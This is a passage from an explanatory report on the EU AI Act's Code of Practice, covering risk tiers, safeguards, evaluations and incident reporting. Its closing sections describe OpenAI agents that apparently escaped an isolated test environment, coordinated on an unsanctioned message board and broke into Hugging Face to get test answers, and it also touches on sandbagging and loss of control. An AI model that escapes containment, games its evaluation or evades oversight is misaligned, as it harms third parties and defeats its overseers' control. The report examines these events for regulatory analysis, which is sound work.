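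The missing summaries are more worrying than the flawed ones. The duty had been binding for five months by then, and the largest companies appear to have put off complying during the year without fines. Nobody seems to have done a comparable count since the AI Office gained its powers in August 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues also found the existing summaries hard to locate, because the Act creates no central register and providers put them in different places under different titles. They recommend that providers use the official title and link to the summary from the model's main page. A public register run by the AI Office would be better still, because it would also show which summaries were missing.

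## How must providers assess systemic risk under the Code?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU. Neither Article 55 nor the Code specifies how much risk is too much. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each provider defines the risk it will accept, tests its model against that definition, and withholds the model if the model fails.

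Suppose the developer of Tern-70B, the imaginary model in the previous section, plans a successor called Tern-2. The developer expects to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and to release the model on 1 September 2027. It has signed the Code, so it must carry out the chapter's ten commitments, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out in full.

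### The Framework and the deadlines

The developer starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. The framework must state when the developer will test its models, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it would need at each level, and who in the company is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

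The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The four-week deadline usually comes first, because providers have to notify before a large training run. If Tern's developer notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027, its deadlines, ignoring public holidays, are as follows.

| Date | What the developer must have done |
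|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Finalised the Framework |
| 8 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the unredacted Framework, within five business days |
| 1 September 2027 | Completed the full risk assessment and sent the Model Report, by the time of release |
| 22 September 2027 | Sent the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay of 15 business days |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated the Model Report, unless an exception applies |
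| 1 September 2028 | Reviewed whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |
| 1 September 2037 | Kept its detailed documentation for ten years |

The Code does not require the AI Office to approve either document. Almost six months before release, the AI Office can read how the company plans to judge Tern-2, but it may not learn the outcome until release day. The company can send the full report even later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company has already sent an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

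Well before the full report, the developer must run lighter tests during training, at points it has chosen and justified in advance. For Tern-2, it might run automated tests at 1, 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP and investigate further if the results look worrying.

OpenAI commits to less in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as both the public summary of its EU Framework and its safety framework under California's SB 53. The company says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. It names no fixed points during training for running them.

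### Identifying the risks

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, whatever its model is like:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could help people carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
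- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. The developer considers the model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as deceiving users) and its circumstances, including the tools it can use and its number of users.

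A risk on this second list counts as systemic only if it has the features in the Act's definition, including being "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A developer could therefore exclude discrimination by arguing that older models discriminate just as much, a difficulty that Hacker and colleagues identified.

The open-ended search seems to have added little in practice. OpenAI's public summary covers only the four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a document first published in 2024, covers CBRN, cyber, manipulation, and a combined category for misaligned models and models that speed up AI research. Both companies manage other risks elsewhere, but neither explains in these documents why it left out risks such as threats to fundamental rights. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion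 of damage in one incident, a measure much better suited to weapons risks than to violations of fundamental rights.

For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. One scenario for Tern-2 might be that a criminal group uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software, breaks into the networks of several hospitals and shuts down their systems for ransom. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

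### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The scenarios help the developer choose its tests. For the hospital attack, it could ask Tern-2 to find flaws in unfamiliar software and then move through a simulated network without setting off alarms. The Code accepts many methods, from sets of questions to experiments that measure how much the model helps people. It also requires some open-ended testing, which may reveal dangers the developer hadn't thought of.

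Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the tools customers are likely to connect to it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and requires enough staff and compute to repeat tests and fix faulty ones.

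Companies differ in how they do this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their published test methods with the Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic varied how much text the model could produce in cyber tests. In some CBRN tests, it counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, which raises the score of any model that succeeds only occasionally.

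The developer must next estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose it thinks that a typical criminal group has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 30% chance of then entering the hospital's network unnoticed, and a 50% chance of then disabling its systems. The group's overall chance is:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%

If Tern-2 without safeguards raised the first figure to 60% and the second to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 12%. With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.6 to 2.4. If each caused €50 million of damage, the model would add €90 million of expected damage a year.

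All these inputs are guesses, and the Code doesn't require numbers. A developer may instead describe the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) therefore overstates the Code's requirements when it lists "quantitative risk indicators" among them. But it is right in its main criticism, that the Code gives companies too little guidance on turning its general requirements into a working system. Given the same evidence about Tern-2, one competent developer could call the risk "moderate" and another could call it "high".

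### Tiers, margins and the decision

The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with the systemic risk tiers in its Framework. It must define these tiers by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. If Tern-2 reached the top tier, the developer would have to add a higher one.

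When a model reaches a tier, the developer needs the safeguards it has set for that tier and must then judge the risk that remains. Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable.

The developer also has to include a safety margin. Suppose its Tier 2 for cyber offence begins when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated attacks, and it allows ten percentage points for better tools that people may build after release and five for abilities its testers may have missed. It would then treat any model that scores at least 35% as Tier 2, including Tern-2, which scores 38%. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify a size. A developer that allowed only five points in total would put the same model in Tier 1.

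OpenAI uses a safety margin but does not fix its size. It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do and has sometimes erred on the side of caution, as with ChatGPT agent.

If the developer finds the risks unacceptable, or expects them to become unacceptable soon, it must act before proceeding, which may mean postponing or restricting the release, or withdrawing a model already on the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. In the hospital example, monitoring that stopped 80% of the additional attacks would reduce the expected increase from 1.8 attacks a year to 0.36. The developer would still have to justify accepting the remaining increase.

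The rule applies to developing a model and using it inside the company, as well as to selling it. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, which is reasonable if nobody steals the model. For misaligned models, Google also covers "high-risk" internal uses. OpenAI covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

The two companies word their published levels quite differently. OpenAI has three tiers for each of three risks, and the table gives the middle tier of each.

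| Risk | OpenAI's Tier 2 | Google's first level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Cyber offence | Gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
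| Harmful manipulation | None published | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at a severe scale |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control |

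OpenAI's public document has no tier for manipulation, which is the clearest gap between it and the Code. The Code requires tiers for manipulation and the three other compulsory risks, though it lets companies use other criteria for some risks outside those four. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release, and describes its approach as exploratory. It may have given the AI Office a fuller version of the document that includes a manipulation tier. But OpenAI writes that it currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks, while the Code requires an estimate for all four.

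Google has a level for manipulation, though it calls that level exploratory too. Its level for loss of control is weaker. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that it is unclear which tests Google would use. Without clear tests, the level is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. The post also criticises Google for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm, which is the only difference between two of its levels.

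### Should providers set their own tiers?

A provider can formally comply with the Code using lenient tiers if it can justify them. The AI Office can challenge the justification, but the Code sets no common standard to compare the tiers with.

The main argument for this arrangement is that companies have to commit to their criteria in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers decide how much risk is tolerable but points out that fixed criteria stop them from changing that level just before a release. Companies also know their own models best, and a regulator that set detailed tiers in 2025 might have chosen tests that were useless by 2027.

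Letting providers set their own risk tiers also made the Code easier to adopt, because many companies already had such tiers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, and Anthropic wrote that the Frameworks required by the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

CSET's argument is weakened by the fact that a company may update its Framework at any time. Nothing in the Code clearly prevents Tern's developer from raising its Tier 2 limit from 50% to 60% in August 2027, after seeing the first test results. The developer would have to record the change and the reasons for it, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, which would make the change embarrassing and perhaps hard to defend.

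The main objection is that the company setting the limit also loses money if its model exceeds it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an argument that investors and compute suppliers will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. A company that needs their money and compute for its next training run may relax its limits, even if its founders care about safety.

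Competition can also weaken a company's tiers by raising the level of risk it will accept. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. This is logical for each release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer determines how careful the others need to be. The Code requires the risks "stemming from the model" to be acceptable, but this wording leaves unclear whether a company may subtract the risks that rivals have already created.

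On balance, self-set tiers are defensible while the methods are immature, but the AI Office should not leave them entirely to the companies. It receives all signatories' unredacted Frameworks, so it could compare them and publish a minimum tier for each of the four risks. It has consulted more than 100 experts on frontier AI, but the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) covers Europe's industry and its access to advanced models, not risk tiers.

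### Safeguards and security

The Code distinguishes between safety mitigations, which make a model less harmful in use, and security mitigations, which protect it from theft. Safety mitigations include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first.

These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model. If Tern-2 runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor requests and block suspicious accounts. Those controls no longer work if anyone can download the model, so the developer would have to rely more on removing dangerous knowledge before release, or show that the model is acceptably safe without such safeguards.

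The developer must decide which attackers it will protect the model against. These must include insiders and a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The developer must also plan for any other attackers it expects, which for a leading model could include foreign intelligence services. The Code counts the model as a possible insider, since it might copy its own parameters out of the company.

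The required measures include keeping a register of every copy of the parameters, encrypting those copies, checking the backgrounds of staff with access, and running the model in isolated environments. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

These duties end once the developer publishes the model's parameters. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

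Google recommends that companies protect models that reach its main misuse levels against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which is close to the Code's minimum. It recommends stronger protection for models that greatly speed up AI research. However, Google may accept weaker security if other companies apply the same level to similar models. The Code's exemption instead depends on whether a more capable model is available to download.

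### Independent evaluators

The developer must also have external evaluators assess Tern-2 for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, outside its control, and expert in both the risk and model testing. The developer must give them adequate time, information and access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Without such a version, they might measure how often Tern-2 refuses to help with a cyberattack but learn little about what it could do if someone bypassed the refusals.

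A company can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already assessed, as explained below, or if the company searched early enough but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. A public call for applications, open for 20 business days, is one example of a sufficient search. A company that can't find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

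The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test a model for abilities such as helping with biological weapons. But a developer could exploit it by advertising on unattractive terms or setting security requirements that hardly anyone could meet. The developer has to justify any missing evaluation in its Model Report, so the AI Office could ask to see the advertisement and the applications. Small and medium-sized companies may ask the AI Office for help. In *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, asks for fuller guidance on external evaluations.

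Published commitments are again weaker than the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The GovAI post criticises Google for involving outsiders only "as needed", without explaining when it would do so or what the outsiders would see. It contrasts Google with Anthropic, which has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. OpenAI and Google may still use external testers, but their public statements make no specific promise that an outsider could hold them to.

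### Models similar to one already assessed

Companies often release smaller or cheaper versions of a leading model. Repeating the whole assessment for each would waste effort, so the Code allows a lighter assessment for a "similarly safe or safer model".

Suppose Tern's developer releases Tern-2 Mini in December 2027 and wants to compare it with Tern-2. Tern-2 can be the reference model if it has completed the full assessment, the AI Office has its Model Report, and the developer has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. For each risk, Mini then has to meet three conditions:

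- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- Mini scores no higher than Tern-2 on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

If Mini passes for cyber offence but not for manipulation, it still needs an external evaluation for manipulation. If it passes for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months. If Tern-2 later stops qualifying as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

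A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. The company needs detailed knowledge of that model, so in practice it is usually one of the company's own older models or an open one. This exception should matter less as new models overtake those from 2025.

The Code disregards minor improvements over the reference model. If each new model became the reference for the next, small gains could add up unnoticed, as they can in capability tests without a fixed baseline. Comparing every model with the last one that went through external evaluation would prevent this, but the Code doesn't clearly require it.

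### Who is responsible inside the company?

Commitment 8 requires the company to assign four responsibilities. At Tern's developer, they might be divided like this:

| Responsibility | Task | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks of particular models and respond to incidents | The heads of research and product |
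| Support and monitoring | Help with risk assessments and check them | A chief risk officer who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the system works | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

A company that adopts a structure like this, suited to its risks, is presumed to meet the measure on allocating responsibilities. Other structures are possible, and small companies may use simpler ones. Separating the roles keeps the person who wants to release Tern-2 on time from being the only one judging whether it is safe. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and compute, and promote a culture in which employees can raise concerns.

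The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, addresses how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It analyses the Code's wording, context and purpose, compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist.

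Google's framework has a single paragraph on governance, which states that the company has defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has procedures for escalating problems. The GovAI post points out that Google doesn't explain who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Code requires a Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility, and one paragraph would be brief even for a summary.

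OpenAI is more specific. Its Irish subsidiary is the provider of its models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives the AI Office a clear body to deal with, but it is less clear how that board would stop a release the American parent wanted, or supervise research in California. OpenAI also presents major changes to its framework to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee may have more influence than the subsidiary's board.

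### The Model Report

Tern's developer must document the results of the whole process in the Model Report. It has to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, and which foreseeable events would invalidate its reasoning. It must report all relevant test results and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. It must also include the external evaluators' reports, if available, and describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

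For every relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. The examples help the AI Office notice, for instance, that the model failed a hacking test only because a tool crashed.

The developer can't remove commercially sensitive passages from the AI Office's copy and may redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office can therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment.

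While Tern-2 is among its developer's most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will come out within a month. It must update the report sooner if new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

OpenAI describes the six-month rule more loosely than the Code does. It promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and treats an update as unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception has no such qualification. The difference is small for one update but could matter for a model that improves a little every month.

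### What the public can check

Most of this evidence is confidential. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive information. Companies don't have to publish a report for similarly safe models. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, several members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and a weakening of the risk assessment rules. They included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act.

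Companies publish a fair amount anyway. OpenAI describes its assessments in "system cards" when it releases models, and Google DeepMind publishes safety reports for models such as Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written legal compliance documents separate from their existing safety policies. OpenAI (2026) explained that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. According to the GovAI post, the separation is unnecessary and Google's decision to keep a single document is welcome. A single document is easier to check because readers don't have to work out which of two sets of promises applies.

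Outside groups have compared these documents with the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the Code's safety measures with existing company practices. METR (2025) used the Code and SB 53 to write a model framework for a hypothetical developer, which companies could use as a starting point.

The most recent overall assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute rated Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and noted its commitment to third-party audits.

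These faults don't all count equally under the Code. A company may use tiers without numbers if they are measurable. But it must describe who is responsible for what, and it needs external evaluations unless an exception applies. The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which it defines as going beyond the best practice that providers generally accept. A company whose Framework only matched its rivals' would therefore fall short.

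## What must providers monitor after release, and which incidents must they report?

Tests before release can't show how millions of people will use a model or which tools they will connect to it. The Code therefore requires signatories to keep monitoring a model with systemic risk while it is on the market. The AI Act also requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm that results. Two incidents in 2026 showed that this definition is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without injuring anyone.

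### Monitoring a released model

Under the Code, published by the European Commission, a company should monitor its model mainly to find out whether the model's risks have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. The company must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, which tools it can use and what effects it has. If the company runs its own products on the model, such as a chatbot, it must also monitor the model inside those products.

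The Code gives examples of how to monitor a model after release. A company can collect feedback from users, provide anonymous reporting channels, pay people who find flaws, and talk regularly to affected groups. It can analyse logs of the model's inputs and outputs while protecting users' privacy, and keep records of customers who break its rules. It can also support academic research, or search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.

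Signatories must take these methods into account but don't have to use all of them. Suppose the developer of Tern-2, the imaginary model from the previous section, analyses its logs and offers a feedback form but never searches public forums. The developer could still comply if its monitoring is "appropriate" overall, though that word is very open to interpretation. If anyone could download Tern-2, the developer would have no logs from other people's computers and would depend much more on public sources.

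### Access for outside evaluators

The Code also requires companies to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, after a model's release, to the most capable version on the market for each systemic risk. The evaluators must also be able to read any reasoning the model writes before it answers, and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt.

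The company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it has published, and may give different groups different access. For example, Tern's developer might let 20 groups test the ordinary version online but only two test the least restricted version, on its own premises. This is reasonable, since a thief could do more damage with the less restricted version. But the company is still choosing its own examiners, and the Code doesn't specify how many are enough.

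In return, the company may not sue evaluators or block their accounts because of their tests or published findings, provided they meet certain conditions. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The company also needs the evaluators' express permission to train its models on the tests.

The company can normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days. If an evaluator told Tern's developer about a flaw on 4 October 2027, the evaluator could publish it after 15 November, ignoring public holidays. The company could ask for a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

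### Which events force a new assessment?

A company that has to update its Model Report early must also repeat the full risk assessment. The Code gives these examples of developments that can require it:

- A condition that the company named in its report as invalidating its reasoning has occurred.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
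- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better tests have become available, or other evidence suggests that the assessment was materially wrong.

The deadline depends on who caused the change. Suppose Tern's developer plans to let Tern-2 operate users' computers from 1 December 2027, which would materially increase what the model can do. The developer must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the feature. If an unrelated company instead releases an add-on with the same effect that day, Tern's developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them after finding out. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

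Similar events can also require a company to review its Safety and Security Framework before the next annual review. The "similar model" may be a competitor's, so a serious accident at OpenAI could require Google or Anthropic to re-examine their own models.

A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The consultant Bas Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act doesn't mention near misses. The Code requires companies to consider them when they identify risks and review their assessments, but not to report each one to the AI Office. The office might learn of a near miss months later from an updated Model Report, or from the report on a serious incident that seems connected to it.

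### What is a serious incident?

Under *Article 3*, point 49, of the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it involves an AI system and "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
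- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the term "serious incident" was abstract before the Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025. That guidance is for providers of high-risk AI systems, who have a separate reporting duty under Article 73, but it interprets the same definition. Under the draft (European Commission, 2025), an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect. If criminals used Tern-2 to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient died because an ambulance had to drive to another hospital, the death could count.

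The draft guidance sets a higher threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that providers must report only infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejected one applicant probably wouldn't meet this test, but one that systematically rejected thousands of women might.

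Article 55(1)(c) applies the definition to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

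### Deadlines under the Code

The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for signatories. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The dates in the last column assume that Tern's developer learns on 6 March 2028 that Tern-2 was involved in an incident.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Date for Tern-2 |
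|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 8 March |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's parameters | 5 days | 11 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 16 March |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 21 March |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because early warning is more useful for an attack or a power failure, which can spread while the authorities are unaware of it. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

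The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it records what it doesn't yet know. After the first report, it must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. To resolve an incident, the company must repair the harm if possible, and assess and reduce the related risks.

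The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed, and any related patterns found through monitoring. If Tern's developer sent its first report on 8 March and resolved the incident on 20 April, it would owe an update by 5 April and the final report by 19 June. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

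The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but these breaches are not among the four harms that define a serious incident in the Act. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two conflict. On a strict reading, the deadline therefore applies only to a breach that also causes one of the four harms, while a broader reading treats every serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident.

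The Commission favours the broader reading. Fischer and Presta note that its Guidelines, which are not binding, count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Under the Code, signatories should also read it in line with the AI Office's guidance and with the aim of reducing systemic risk. A signatory would therefore be unwise to ignore a serious breach, but a provider that hasn't signed could argue that the Act itself requires less. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives providers some leeway.

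### Hugging Face and RubyGems

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and confined its agents to an isolated environment without internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

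Nobody seems to have told the agents to do this. An independent investigation by METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. It also notified the AI Office, which later judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

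The RubyGems incident had happened two months earlier. RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software written in the language Ruby. It accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May, and its operators deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, security researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but said they had done so only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information.

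According to Euractiv's 18 September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers alleged that the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI was unable to confirm this. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

The table compares the two incidents with the Act's definition, and adds the category of cybersecurity breaches from the Code and the Guidelines.

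| Harm | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None known | New registrations stopped, but only for four days |
| Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | None publicly established | None publicly established |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, since agents compromised part of the company's systems | Arguable but weaker, since the known harm is mainly the clean-up and the suspension |
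| Serious cybersecurity breach (Code and Guidelines only) | Yes | Probably, if the researchers are right |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

Harm to property is the most promising basis for a duty to report. Hugging Face had intruders in its systems, and investigating and repairing such a breach costs money. The Act doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as "serious", or whether the cost of securing a computer system counts as harm to property. If that cost counts, causation is easy to establish, because Hugging Face would not have incurred it without OpenAI's agents.

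Fischer and Presta disagree, saying the definition arguably does not cover the attack. They find no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. For this they cite Bastians and Herbosch, who reached the opposite conclusion about Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena, who were mainly considering US law, also describe the monetary harm as limited.

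The case for a duty to report is uncertain under the Act's text alone, because so little is public about the harm the breach caused. The Guidelines make it much stronger, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and nobody disputes that this was a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. If it first learned of its agents' involvement on 16 July, its report was due by 21 July.

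The second half of Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion is easier to accept, because a reporting duty that depends on harm leaves it partly to chance whether the regulator hears about a dangerous failure. Suppose the same agents had escaped in the same way but broken into an abandoned server. OpenAI's controls would have failed just as badly, and the AI Office would have had just as much reason to know about it. But without serious harm to anybody, the incident would probably be a near miss, which OpenAI would not have to report.

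There is a separate dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and OpenAI had not released the model. He also reads Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to models already on the market.

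That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI did not intend a real-world test, but its agents acted in the real world. The exemption presumably exists to spare researchers paperwork, which is a poor reason to excuse a developer whose experiment has damaged someone else's property.

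The Commission also takes a broad view, telling Tech Policy Press that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Commitment 9 covers incidents throughout a model's life, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. The exemption is also harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, if that model was already on the EU market. None of this settles the matter, because neither the Commission's statement nor the Code can override Article 2(8).

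### Did OpenAI have to report RubyGems?

The case for requiring a report on the RubyGems incident is weaker under the Act's definition. RubyGems lost four days of new registrations and had to clean up its registry, but it recovered, so the disruption was not irreversible. Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required a report, but neither identifies a listed harm that would have made one compulsory. Euractiv also notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be.

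Under the broader reading, the answer depends on disputed facts. If OpenAI's agents uploaded malicious files and tried to exploit a flaw, this looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If they only used the registry to reach public web pages, it may have been a misuse of the service with little lasting effect. OpenAI's own records are probably the best evidence of what happened, so OpenAI both decides whether to report and holds most of the information others would need to challenge that decision.

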